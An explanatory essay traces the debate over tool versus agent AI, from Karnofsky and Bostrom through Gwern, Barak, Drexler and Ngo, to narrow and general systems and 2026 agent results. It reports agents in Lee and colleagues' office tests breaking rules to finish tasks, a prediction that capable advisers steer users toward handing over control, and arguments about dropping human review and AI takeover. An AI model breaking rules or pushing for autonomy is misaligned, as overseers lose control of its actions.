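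An oracle may be either a tool or an agent whose only permitted action is to answer questions. Karnofsky had complained that the institute discussed only the agent, an AI locked in a box with its own aims. Bostrom saw advantages in both kinds. They are easier to confine, and even an oracle that people don't trust can be useful when its answers are hard to find but easy to verify. People could also put the same question to several oracles and compare the answers. But an oracle would give its operator great power, with little protection against asking foolish questions. Bostrom also considered a genie that shows a preview of the result before acting, much like a coding agent that asks for approval before it makes a change.

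He was more skeptical that avoiding goals would make a tool safe. Participants in *Superintelligence 16* understood him to argue that a strong enough search process is more or less a goal. A program that searches a huge range of plans for the one that scores highest will find strange and harmful plans if the scoring leaves something out, whether or not anyone calls it an agent. Some participants answered that a tool does nothing until someone asks, and that this alone makes it safer. Both points can be true, because a powerful search program can return a disastrous answer to an assigned question and then halt, having pursued only what it was assigned. The participants also asked whether people would keep using tools if human review was slow and scarce compared with AI.

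### Karnofsky's later view

Karnofsky changed his mind about much of this, for reasons he gave in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (Open Philanthropy, 2016). In 2012 he had guessed that the difference between tools and agents explained why few AI experts supported the institute. After Bostrom's book came out, he saw no AI researchers criticize it on those grounds, which made him doubt that the distinction mattered at all.

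He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, and now thought it might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. In 2011 he had argued that trial and error could produce a strong chess program but not general intelligence, because a general program would need a perfect simulation of the real world to practice in. He now added that reinforcement learning and deep learning, which trains large networks, made it extremely hard to see how a system reached its answers. Karnofsky still thought the tool approach had potential, but saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible. He did not say that agents were safer than he had thought.

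### The predictions as they stood in 2014

Neither side gave dates for its forecasts, and some were asides in longer arguments. The table restates them as claims that evidence could confirm or refute.

| Question | Karnofsky, 2011–2012 | His critics, 2011–2014 | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What form will general AI take? | By default, a tool that reports to people | Yudkowsky: tools are not the obvious default, since most software acts unasked | Whether the first broadly capable systems mainly advise, and whether that lasts as they improve |
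| How hard is it to turn a tool into an agent? | Probably easy, but not certainly | Tallinn: a trivial program is enough | Whether ordinary code around a question-answering system makes a capable agent |
| Can people see how it reaches its answers? | Yes, through well-designed displays | Yudkowsky: only with great effort, since most AI methods are opaque | Whether developers can explain a general system's answers from its inner workings |
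| How will developers build it? | By understanding intelligence and then programming it | Tallinn: more likely by using early versions to develop later ones | Whether developers can write down the methods the first general systems use |
| Who will do the best work? | In any field, people with computers will surpass unaided people before computers alone do | Armstrong: agents will be much more useful for complex plans that involve research | Trials that compare people, people with AI, and AI alone on the same work |
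| Will its advice favor its own autonomy? | There is no reason to expect manipulation | Armstrong: yes, and more so as it becomes more capable | Whether capable advisers steer users toward handing over control |

If general AI arrived as a question-answering program and developers soon turned it into an agent, Karnofsky would have been right about how it started and Tallinn about how easily it changed. Without a deadline, people who expected agents could keep saying that agents were still coming. One of them set a deadline in the comments on *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction?* (2023). The commenter would admit to having been very wrong if the most general systems of 2028 still couldn't take long series of actions without human involvement, and nobody had deliberately held them back.

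## 2016 onward: the argument that competition and learning favor agents

The competitive pressure that Tallinn had raised with Karnofsky is central to Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, updated several times since).

The essay makes two arguments, and either could be right without the other. The economic argument is that agents will displace tools, because having people approve each step slows the work down and because users want results rather than advice. The learning argument is that a system which chooses its own data, computation and experiments will become more intelligent than one that uses what it is given. If so, agents would also give better advice than tools. Neither argument requires agents to have independent goals, and the users in the economic argument want systems that do what they are asked.

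### People as the slowest step

Gwern starts from Amdahl's law, which computer designers use to work out how much a faster part speeds up a whole system. If a fraction *p* of a job can run *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a job takes 60 minutes, including 6 that a person spends reviewing the result. If software does the other 54 minutes of work 50 times faster, that part takes just over a minute, and the whole job runs about 8.5 times faster (*p* = 0.9, *s* = 50). Even infinitely fast software would make the job only 10 times faster, because the 6 minutes of review would remain.

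At first, dropping the review would hardly matter. It matters more as everything else gets faster:

| Speed-up of the other work | Minutes with review | Minutes without review | Gain from dropping the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 54 | 1.1 times faster |
| 10-fold | 11.4 | 5.4 | 2.1 times faster |
| 50-fold | 7.1 | 1.1 | 6.6 times faster |
| 500-fold | 6.1 | 0.1 | 57 times faster |

A firm could therefore keep approvals for years and then drop them quickly, without having changed its opinion of the reviewers.

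Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. If a person accounted for half the delay in each decision, faster software could at most double the trading speed, and rivals would get to the best trades first. Trading firms therefore keep most people out of the process, which makes it hard to step in when something breaks. In August 2012, Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes because of faulty software.

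Amdahl's law describes how long one job takes, but many firms care more about how many jobs they finish. A firm with 1,000 jobs can run them side by side while ten people review the results, so the reviews add more to its costs than to its delays. It can also have people check only the riskiest tenth of the jobs, which cuts the average time per job in the example from 7.1 minutes to 1.7. The economic argument is strongest where each step has to wait for the one before, as in a coding task with hundreds of steps.

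Gwern also argues that advice is only a substitute for what people want. Drivers want directions only so they can arrive, and investors want share tips only so they can profit. That is true when people already know which outcome they want. But someone looking for a house learns what they want partly by rejecting suggestions, so an agent that bought the best match on the first day might buy the wrong house. Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to use them to continue.

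### When a review is worth its cost

A slow review can be worth keeping if it catches expensive mistakes. Suppose a review costs $6 and a missed error costs $300. The review is worth its cost when the chance that it catches an error exceeds 6/300, or 2%. That chance depends on both the reviewer and the software. If the software errs in 5% of jobs and the reviewer notices half of the errors, the review catches an error in 2.5% of jobs and saves an average of $7.50 per job, which is more than the $6 it costs. If the software's error rate falls to 3%, the review saves only $4.50 per job, and the firm is better off without it.

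As with Horvitz's threshold, asking a person is more worthwhile when the stakes are higher. If a missed error costs $30,000, the review needs only a 0.02% chance of catching it to be worth its cost.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If the reviewer spoils a correct result in 1% of jobs, that costs another $3 per job, and the review must catch errors in 3% of jobs to pay for itself. Gwern expects reviewers to get worse over time, because people who mostly approve a machine's choices lose the skill to check them, like drivers who follow navigation directions without thinking. Gwern also points out that human error now causes most airline accidents, and doubts that pilots make flights safer overall. But accident statistics can't show whether they do, because they leave out the accidents that pilots prevented.

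A firm weighs the $6 only against losses it bears itself. If most of the $300 falls on a customer or a supplier, the firm may drop a review whose total benefit exceeds its cost. Competition would then favor agents even though they left people worse off overall, unless liability rules made the firm pay for the errors.

### Choosing what to learn from

Suppose a factory has made 1,023 numbered batches of a part, and at some point a machine went out of adjustment and spoiled every batch from then on. An inspector who tests the middle batch learns which half contains the first bad one, and can then test the middle of that half. Repeating this finds the first bad batch in at most ten tests, while testing batches in random order would take about 680 on average.

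Choosing the most informative example in this way is called active learning. The inspection is also an adaptive experiment, because each result determines the next test. Medical researchers use the same principle when they stop a trial early because the results are clear, often with only a fraction of the patients a fixed plan would require.

Gwern finds this advantage at every level of machine learning. A network can choose which parts of an input to concentrate on, and a training program can choose which examples to use next. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves. It then played against itself, explored positions missing from the human records, and improved from professional to superhuman level. Passive data is least useful for tasks that take a long series of precise actions. For example, a record of random robot-arm movements would probably contain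 no successful grip. A system could not learn to grip from that record, but a robot can learn by repeatedly trying its best guess and correcting it.

But a system can choose what to learn from and still wait for approval before acting. Gwern uses "agent" so broadly that even a network choosing where to look in a picture is taking an action. The factory's program could print "test batch 512" and leave the testing to a technician, who would have to approve only ten tests. Karnofsky had similarly said in 2012 that a planner could recommend collecting more data. AlphaGo's practice games involved millions of moves, too many for people to approve, but the moves didn't need approval because they had no effect outside the computer. The learning argument favors autonomy in the outside world only when the useful experiments happen there and come too fast for people to approve.

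YouTube, one of Gwern's examples, used to predict which video a user would watch next. It switched to a system that used reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations, and the lead researcher called this the site's largest single launch improvement in two years. The user still decides what to watch, so autonomy stayed low. Gwern suspects that Google Maps, Karnofsky's model of a tool, has changed in a similar way, because Google probably tests versions on its users and keeps those that increase use. In such cases a person approves every step, but the program also serves a goal the company chose.

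Gwern concedes that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. An untrained language model would almost never write a working program by chance, so it would have almost no success to reinforce. Developers therefore first train models to predict text. According to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, they improved their models from 2018 to 2023 mainly by scaling up this stage, and have since added large amounts of reinforcement learning.

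In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to predict moves in human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, and looked for the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between the two stages. When they had little computation, using nearly all of it for prediction worked best. As the amount grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% in a model with 20 million weights. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning made the model more likely to choose correct moves that it had almost never chosen before, but also some wrong ones.

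Commercial developers get similar gains at a much larger scale. The larger model in Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) learned to predict from 30 trillion fragments of text, images and sound. After further preparation, Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning with coding and other agent tasks, which raised the model's score on DeepSWE, a test of software work, from 58.4 to 72.6. A simple fixed rule, rather than the model, selected informative tasks. The training software skipped any task on which all 16 of the model's attempts succeeded or all failed, because those results could not show which attempts were better.

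These results support a weaker version of the learning argument. Feedback on a model's own attempts adds skills that the model did not get from prediction, but only after a great deal of passive learning. Some researchers dispute that high capability needs goal-directed training at all.

### Whether an agent can do whatever a tool can

Gwern also gives a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can match any tool by only giving advice, and it can do better wherever acting helps. Because the agent has all of the tool's options and more, its best option is at least as good as the tool's.

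The proof assumes that the agent chooses well. Gwern says it needs enough data to learn when not to act, and enough time for the benefits of trial and error to exceed the losses. Outside a simulation, those losses are real. Suppose an agent could act on 1,000 invoices without asking, saving $1 on each of 900 but losing $20 on each of the other 100. If it acted only on the 900, it would gain $900. If it also mistakenly acted on 50 of the others, it would lose $1,000 on those and end up $100 worse off than a tool that never acted.

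Current agents don't reliably stop when they should. In the office tests by Lee and colleagues, pressure to finish made agents more likely to break a rule instead of stopping. Rewarding only finished tasks can make this worse, because the agent gets no credit for declining. To avoid this, developers would have to include tasks in which declining is the right answer.

Even an agent with perfect judgment could cost more to use than a tool. The firm is responsible for any payment the agent makes, so it may need audits and insurance that it wouldn't need for a program with no access to the accounts. An auditor can quickly confirm that a program can only read the ledger, but it is much harder to confirm that one that can make payments will never misuse that power. A buyer may therefore reasonably pay more for a system that can't act, just as a company may require two signatures on large payments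 even though it trusts both people.

### Chess teams

Gwern cites "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs, as evidence that human partners can become a burden. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By the early 2000s the players, often not grandmasters, let programs do most of the playing and picked among their suggestions. From about 2007, in Gwern's account, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, even slips of the mouse. The main job left for people was preparing openings.

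*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, distinguishes two ways to measure such a team. If *P* is performance, *H* the human and *A* the engine, then

augmentation = *P*(*H* + *A*) − *P*(*H*)

synergy = *P*(*H* + *A*) − the larger of *P*(*H*) and *P*(*A*).

Suppose a player scores 20 points alone, the engine scores 90, and the two together score 85. Augmentation is 65 points, the player's gain from using the engine, but synergy is −5, because the engine would do better alone. The review calls a human in this position an "asymmetric error channel" because the person has few chances to improve a move and many to spoil one.

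The date of the turning point is less clear than Gwern's account suggests. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) reports that teams beat both the best people and the best engines in tournaments held from 2005 to 2008. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared 850 team performances from those tournaments with 849 by engines alone from the same years, using an engine released in 2013 to evaluate the moves. Teams took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they chose the 2013 engine's preferred move, but did slightly worse than engines alone when ranked by the average size of their errors.

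Whether people helped also depended on how long they had to think. *Rise of the Machines....Again* (2013) quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who wrote that people had not improved on engines in games of 30 or 60 seconds for some time. Some commentators thought this had also become true of 90-minute games, but not of games with a day for each move. Even that much time may no longer help. A commenter in *ELO rating*, a thread on the chess site Lichess, counted 126 draws and no wins in a correspondence world championship that began in 2022, in which players used engines. The draws suggest that nobody added enough to win, though they don't show that people added errors. Cowen noted in *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) that a program now also chooses between engines, which used to be a human job.

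Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) made the most systematic comparison, studying the same 112 people in ordinary chess, in team chess and in tournaments where people only selected and tuned the engines. In ordinary games, players rated one standard deviation higher were about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In team games, a player's rating no longer predicted wins, though stronger players still lost slightly less often. Draws made up 39% of ordinary games, 54% of team games and 77% of engine games.

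Chess suits computers unusually well. Everyone agrees that the aim is to win, the rules are fixed, both sides see the whole board, the result is clear, and a program can practice on millions of games without harming anyone. Matching invoices to purchase orders has most of these features, and so does writing code that thorough tests can check. Settling a dispute with a supplier has few of them, because the negotiator has to guess at some of the facts, can't replay the conversation, and may have to decide what the firm wants from the relationship.

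Even in chess, human-computer teams were still beating the best engines about a decade after Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. Engines later made human partners unnecessary, but they are still narrow systems with an assigned goal, so an autonomous system can win a competition without general intelligence or independent goals.

### Barak's reply

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, accepts that agents are economically useful but disputes the dangers others infer from this. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (Barak and Edelman, 2022), he and Ben Edelman classified systems by how far ahead their goals lie. A system that drives a car, trades shares or writes software to a specification has a short-term goal, and people can check the result soon afterward. A system that plans a company's strategy for the next decade has a long-term goal. Barak and Edelman expected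 most of AI's power to come from short-term systems, including ones that act on their own.

They argued that AI could take control from people only if systems with long-term goals clearly outperformed people assisted by AI with short-term goals. They imagined two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other with AI engineers and advisers under a human chief executive. They doubted that the all-AI firm would have much advantage, because the distant future is unpredictable, like the weather, and beyond some point more intelligence doesn't improve the forecast.

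They cited Swedish army entrance tests as evidence. Men who went on to run large companies averaged 6.7, compared with 7.4 for doctors, but earned three times as much. This suggests that companies don't choose leaders mainly for their test scores. The scores are little help in predicting how well a strategist far more intelligent than any person would do. An AI chief executive might also win by noticing mistakes and changing course faster than a person, even if it couldn't predict any further ahead.

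Barak and Edelman also expected reinforcement learning to struggle with long-term strategy. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, only about 0.6% of 100-step attempts reach a reward. Gwern argued that this same rarity of rewards is why a learner needs to choose its own actions and return to promising paths. A coding system can do this by restarting a failed task thousands of times, but nobody can rerun a decade of a company's history. When Barak and Edelman wrote, reinforcement learning had had little success outside games and similar settings. Results such as Xiaomi's show that it now works for software tasks, which the pair had already classed as short-term.

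*GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (Barak, 2023) compared a language model to a forklift, which lends its strength to whoever drives it. In a reply to Gwern in the comments, Barak said he was not claiming that tools alone could deliver the same economic benefits, or that people must always stay in the loop. He argued that agents get most of their intelligence from a non-agent predictor, which he said accounted for 99.9% of the computation. Because many agents can use the same predictor, he expected many competing agents rather than a single dominant one, though he added that this might not be safer. A commenter replied that developers can easily turn predictors into agents, and that competition pushes them to do so.

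Barak's figure is now out of date for some models. For Xiaomi's $2.6 million of reinforcement learning to be 0.1% of the total, the rest of the training would have had to cost about $2.6 billion, far more than a model of that size needs. The share of computation is also a poor guide to danger, because a short final stage of training might determine how a model uses what it knows.

Amdahl's law supports Barak's view in a different way. If a person has to approve every step, the approvals can soon take up most of the time a job takes, whereas having a person set a company's goals once a quarter causes almost no delay. Competition therefore puts much more pressure on firms to drop step-by-step approval than to let AI choose their goals. That would change if goals had to be revised every hour, or if AI became so much better at choosing them that firms with human leaders fell behind.

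## 2019 onward: general capability from many bounded services, and how narrow systems have fared

Barak and Edelman expected most of AI's power to come from systems with short-term goals. Three years earlier, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, had described how a large enough collection of such systems could do everything people hoped to get from AGI. In his report *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), he agreed that the economy would want very broad abilities, but argued that no single system needed to have them all.

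### What a service is

Drexler calls the parts of such a collection AI services. In a 2018 talk he described a service as doing something that someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". His favorite example is translation, where a system takes in text, produces it in another language, and then stops. A good translator of chemistry books has to know chemistry, and a good translator of novels has to understand people, so Drexler thought the best translation system would know almost everything about the world but still only translate.

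He expected training to keep a service on its task. Developers of a translation service, for example, want good translations at low cost, so training discourages any computation that doesn't improve the translation. Components optimized this way, he wrote, "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". But a system focused on its task may still do harm to complete it. The office agents that Lee and colleagues tested broke rules to finish their assigned work.

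Drexler also distinguished learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. In people the two abilities usually go together, but developers can train a program, stop the training and sell copies that never learn further. A system can therefore be superb at one job without being able to learn another.

### How services could add up to general ability

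No fixed list of services covers every task. Drexler's solution was to make the development of new services a service too.

Suppose the firm with the invoices starts buying from Poland and wants software to match Polish credit notes to its orders. A development service would ask the manager what counts as a match and suggest some designs. It would combine existing components for translation and bookkeeping, train any that were missing, test the result on old invoices and deliver the product. Later it would collect errors from every firm using the product and release a better version. If this works for any task someone can describe, the collection of services is general even though each service is limited. Drexler called the result "comprehensive AI services" and said that "comprehensive" served the same purpose as "general" in AGI. He avoided the term AGI because people usually took it to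 mean a single agent, often one that improves itself.

AI research could speed up in the same way. It consists of human tasks, so if AI can eventually automate every human task, it can eventually automate AI research. By 2017 researchers had already used reinforcement learning to design parts of neural networks and the algorithms that train them, although people still had to define the range of designs to search. Later projects can use each improvement, so progress can accelerate without any program rewriting itself. Karnofsky had suggested stopping a self-improving program after a set number of rounds, but Drexler's scheme has no such program.

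Drexler accepted that many services would be agents, including self-driving cars, which plan and act. But he saw agents as one kind of product among many, and thought the process that develops them didn't have to be an agent. He expected basic research to need little supervision, because its results don't directly affect the outside world. Applications would need more, but he considered human guidance part of making a product that people want. For the largest decisions, he expected leaders to ask for several plans and choose among them. His example was a military commander weighing the effect on enemy forces against civilian deaths and international opinion.

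Drexler argued that services could provide nearly everything the economy would gain from a self-modifying general agent. He still thought that someone would probably build such an agent unless others actively prevented it, that advanced services would make it easier to build, and that it could be dangerous.

### The case for a single system

Richard Ngo accepted part of Drexler's forecast in *Comments on CAIS* (2019). He thought services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system surpassed people at nearly everything. But he also thought that powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

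Combining services is hard partly because someone has to decide what each one does and what it passes to the next. If the firm's translation service passes on only English text, the matching service gets no indication that a Polish term was ambiguous. A network trained on the whole job can learn what information to keep. Ngo pointed out that such networks were already beating systems with hand-designed parts, and thought this was because people don't understand the best ways to represent a problem.

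Some tasks may be impossible to split among services. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's view in mind, revise that impression as he went, and draw on much of what he knew. He couldn't see how one service could understand an idea while another wrote the essay about it. He added that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services needed the same faculties, it would be more efficient to build them once, in a single system that could pick up new tasks quickly.

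Ngo also worried about whatever coordinated the services. It would need to understand the world broadly and follow plans over long periods, so it would look much like the agent that Drexler hoped to avoid. If a chief executive could no longer improve on the system's advice, the owners might remove the executive and tell the system to maximize shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this last case was dangerous.

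Drexler had argued in his report that a unified agent also has to coordinate its abilities, so combining them in one system hides the work of integration without reducing it. He suggested describing tasks and services as long lists of numbers, with similar ones close together, so that a system could find a suitable service for a new task by looking for the nearest ones. He also doubted that most fields have much to share. A chemical company's chemists, accountants and engineers have to coordinate, but would gain little from merging their daily work. In his talk, he asked what single reward could train a system in organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots, and why anyone would consider that one task.

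OpenAI published GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report, and later language models learned both chemistry and Greek, though not tennis, from the single objective of predicting text. This changed the economics. Suppose it costs $10 million to train a narrow system from scratch for each task, while a general model costs $500 million and another $100,000 to adapt to each task. For ten tasks, the narrow systems cost $100 million in total and the general model costs $501 million. From the 51st task on, the general model is cheaper overall, and each further task costs a hundredth of what a new narrow system would.

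Drexler reconsidered his report in 2023. He wrote that he had imagined specialized systems providing specialized services, but language models had shown that one technology could provide many of them. He conceded that this weakened his argument about the complexity of unified agents, though not decisively, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unified agents were more valuable. He thought general models made focused services easier to create, since a developer could adapt one model to many limited jobs. He also noted that language models had learned a great deal about the world without acting in it.

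So Drexler was wrong about where the breadth would be, but not about whether a broad system can do a bounded job. His own translation example already combined wide knowledge with a narrow task. Jack Clark (2026), in the newsletter *Import AI 441*, credits him with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of improving services rather than as an inscrutable independent agent. Owen Cotton-Barratt's essay *How and why to read Drexler on AI* (2026) is largely sympathetic, but a summary of it lists when people might still want agents among the questions Drexler has left underexplored. In arguing against unified agents, Drexler also explained why services could do any task a unified agent could, but wrote much less about which would be faster or cheaper.

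### Narrow systems and what they beat

Specialized systems have produced some of the most useful results in AI. The table gives four examples, the first three of which date from before 2025.

| Narrow system | Compared with | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2020), predicts the shapes of proteins | Other prediction programs | Median error of 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best | About 11 days of training on 128 processor cores, then minutes for a typical protein |
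| GraphCast (2023), forecasts weather | Europe's leading physics-based forecast | More accurate on 90% of 1,380 measures | About four weeks of training on 32 chips, then under a minute on one chip for a ten-day forecast |
| A language model with 770 million weights (2023), trained for one reasoning test | PaLM, a general model with 540 billion weights | Higher score on that test | Labeled examples, plus explanations that PaLM generated |
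| A tiny network for hard sudoku puzzles (2025) | Three general language models, answering directly | Solved 87%, against 0% | About 1,000 original training puzzles |

AlphaFold's result came from a blind contest in which groups predicted structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Its typical error was about an ångström, which is roughly the size of an atom and close to the uncertainty in some measurements. Measuring a structure in a laboratory can take months or years. Every serious rival in 2020 was also a specialized program, so the contest did not test narrow AI against general AI. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, added DNA, RNA and many drug-like molecules, but it still could not do tasks outside biology. A general agent that needs a protein's shape can run such a program.

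GraphCast was compared with a physics-based simulation of the atmosphere. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run a machine-learned system alongside its physics-based one since February 2025. The Centre reports that the new system improves on the old by up to 20% on some measures and uses about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. It still starts from an estimate of the current weather produced by the conventional system. Knowledge of law or Portuguese would not improve either system, because the task is always to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one, represented as a grid of numbers.

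The two small models did compete with general ones. The reasoning model beat a system about 700 times its size, but only after learning from that system's explanations. This resembles Drexler's separation of development from products, since a broad system helped build a narrow one that takes less compute to run. The sudoku result depends heavily on the rules of the comparison. The general models had to produce the finished grid themselves, whereas a coding agent can write a short program that solves any sudoku. The agent needs its general ability only for the minute or so it takes to write the program, which is itself entirely narrow.

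### Diagnosis and physics in 2026

General models have also taken on work that people train for years to do. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI reported that its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases, against 36% for physicians. The system and the physicians worked separately through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before naming a disease.

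Microsoft had published a first study of the system in June 2025. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports that the system diagnosed up to 85% of 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 19.9% for 21 generalist physicians. *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* (The Stack, 2025) notes that the physicians had to work without search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI. Their score is therefore weak evidence of how physicians perform with their usual resources, or with the system's help.

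MAI-DxO serves a narrow purpose but is built on general models. *Microsoft's new AI tool may be four times better at detecting disease* (2025) describes the 2025 version as a scaffold that queried models from five companies and had them imitate a panel of physicians. One model in the panel suggested diagnoses, while another looked for evidence against them. OpenAI's o3 was right in about 79% of cases on its own, but ordered roughly $7,850 worth of tests per case. The panel, running on the same model, was right in 80% and ordered about $2,400 worth. By this rough comparison, the general model supplied nearly all the accuracy, and dividing the work into roles mainly saved money.

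Breadth is useful here because patients don't arrive already sorted by specialty. A program that reads heart scans can't detect that a heart problem began with an infection abroad. Specialists might have done better than the generalist physicians on cases in their own fields, but someone would first have had to send each case to the right specialist.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 49 of 50 calculations correctly in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026), a test of how well AI agents solve theoretical physics problems on their own.

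For each problem, a physicist had already decided what to calculate and what a final answer would look like. Completing a whole research project takes more work. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tests agents on such projects. At its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra averaged 1.7 hours and $27 per run. Half the runs cost about $15 or less, but one in 20 cost more than $90.

GPT-6 Astra is a general product that people use for programming and office work as well as physics calculations. A model trained only on physics and mathematics might do those calculations equally well, so they may not require a general model. Testing this would require comparing two models with similar training budgets, one broad and one restricted to those two subjects.

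### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. Mathematicians had long wondered whether the solutions always behave well or whether, as Quanta Magazine puts it, some infinitesimally small part of a fluid can begin to flow infinitely fast. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for an answer. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that such a "blowup" can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

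About 10,000 agents, working "largely autonomously", found the proof in 88 hours, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* (2026). OpenAI, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, said the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion word fragments on this problem. It said GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI has not disclosed what the internal model costs to run. At the public price Willison gives for GPT-6 Astra, $50 per million fragments, the output would have cost $6.5 million, more than six times the prize.

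The run was both an autonomous agent system and, with one reservation, a bounded service. Autonomy was high because nobody approved the agents' individual steps. But the goal was assigned throughout, since OpenAI chose the problem, the result was a single proof, and the work ended when the agents found it. The reservation is that Drexler's services have limits on time and resources, while the 88 hours was how long the agents took, not a deadline. A run that continues until it succeeds may have no limit on the time and resources it uses, even if its goal is bounded.

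It also bears on the argument between Drexler and Ngo. Thousands of agents shared the work, as Drexler would have expected, but it did not divide neatly. The agents sent about 270 messages each on average, which suggests they had to keep one another informed as their ideas changed. OpenAI describes a single internal system, so the agents were not 10,000 kinds of specialist. Division of labor can therefore be useful even when the workers are copies of one model.

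Mathematics is an easy field in which to let agents work unsupervised, because a false lemma wastes only computation and Lean catches it before anyone relies on the proof. The same 10,000 agents negotiating with suppliers could do a lot of damage in 88 hours, and no program could check afterward whether they had negotiated well.

Two mathematicians may have been close behind OpenAI, or ahead of it. Tristan Buckmaster had spent months on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and disputes how OpenAI got its result so quickly. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's announcement came 12 hours after one from Buckmaster about his work with Alpöge. A problem of this kind may therefore not strictly need thousands of agents that run without people, though anyone who wants to solve it first may still need agents.

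### Where breadth has paid

Broad capability has been most useful when requests vary and nobody can predict what knowledge they will require, as with difficult diagnoses, letters from suppliers, and programming for customers in many different trades. It also helps with jobs too rare to justify a system of their own, such as reading a single Polish contract. In research, a general model can move between reading papers, writing code and doing algebra without losing track of the question.

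General capability has helped least on tasks where the inputs are all of the same kind, past examples are plentiful, and people agree on how to score the result. Examples include forecasting weather, predicting protein structures, and reading amounts and due dates from a million similar invoices. For the invoices, a small model can be accurate enough and much cheaper.

For such repetitive work, the choice depends on volume. If a narrow system costs *D* to build and *s* per use, and a general model costs *g* per use and does the job equally well, the narrow system is cheaper overall when the number of uses exceeds

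*D* / (*g* − *s*).

Suppose the narrow system costs $50,000 to build and 0.02 cents per invoice to run, while the general model costs 1 cent per invoice. The narrow system then pays for itself after about 5.1 million invoices. If the general model's price falls to 0.1 cents, the narrow system pays for itself only after 62.5 million invoices, more than most firms will ever receive.

Prices have fallen at least that fast. Stanford University's AI Index found that the price of matching GPT-3.5's score on a common test of knowledge dropped from $20 to 7 cents per million word fragments between November 2022 and October 2024. Buyers can now choose among general models at very different prices. In the physics projects of *FrontierPhysics*, a run of GPT-6.1 Sol cost $5.33 and took about as long as a $27 run of GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting. A run of GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, cost 68 cents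 at its highest setting.

General models also make narrow systems cheaper to build, because they can label the training examples and write much of the code. If that cuts the $50,000 in the example to $5,000, the narrow system pays for itself after 6.25 million invoices, close to the original break-even point. Cheaper general models therefore take over small and varied jobs first, while high-volume work can stay with specialized systems that general models helped to build. For weather and proteins, accuracy still matters more than price, so a forecaster would gain nothing by switching to a language model that made worse forecasts.

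## 2019 to 2026: how the aim of human-like AI steers research and investment

Firms can choose only among the systems that developers build. Several economists argue that developers build too many systems that replace people and too few that make people more capable, partly because the AI field's main goal is to match human intelligence. The economists have decades of data on how automation affects wages, but far less on why developers prefer automation.

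### What automation does to wages

*Automation and New Tasks* (2019), by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, treats production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines. New technology can affect workers in three ways. Automating a task displaces the people who did it. Automation also makes production cheaper, which can raise output and, with it, the demand for people in the remaining tasks. Finally, technology can create new tasks that people do better than machines, as databases did when companies needed people to run them.

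Total wages equal the value of output multiplied by labor's share of it. Suppose an industry produces $100 million worth of goods through ten equally valuable tasks. People do eight of the tasks and earn $80 million. If a machine takes over one of them, labor's share falls to 70%, and total wages fall unless the value of output grows by at least a seventh.

| Change | Tasks that people do | Output | Total wages |
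|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 10 | $100 million | $80 million |
| A machine slightly cheaper than the workers takes one task | 7 of 10 | $101 million | $70.7 million |
| A machine far cheaper than the workers takes one task | 7 of 10 | $120 million | $84 million |
| The slightly cheaper machine takes one task, and people gain two new ones | 9 of 12 | $110 million | $82.5 million |

Acemoglu and Restrepo call the machine in the second row a "so-so" technology because it replaces workers for little gain. With self-checkout, for example, the shop saves some wages, but shoppers do most of the cashier's work. In their model, mediocre automation can be worse for workers than excellent automation, which at least makes the industry grow.

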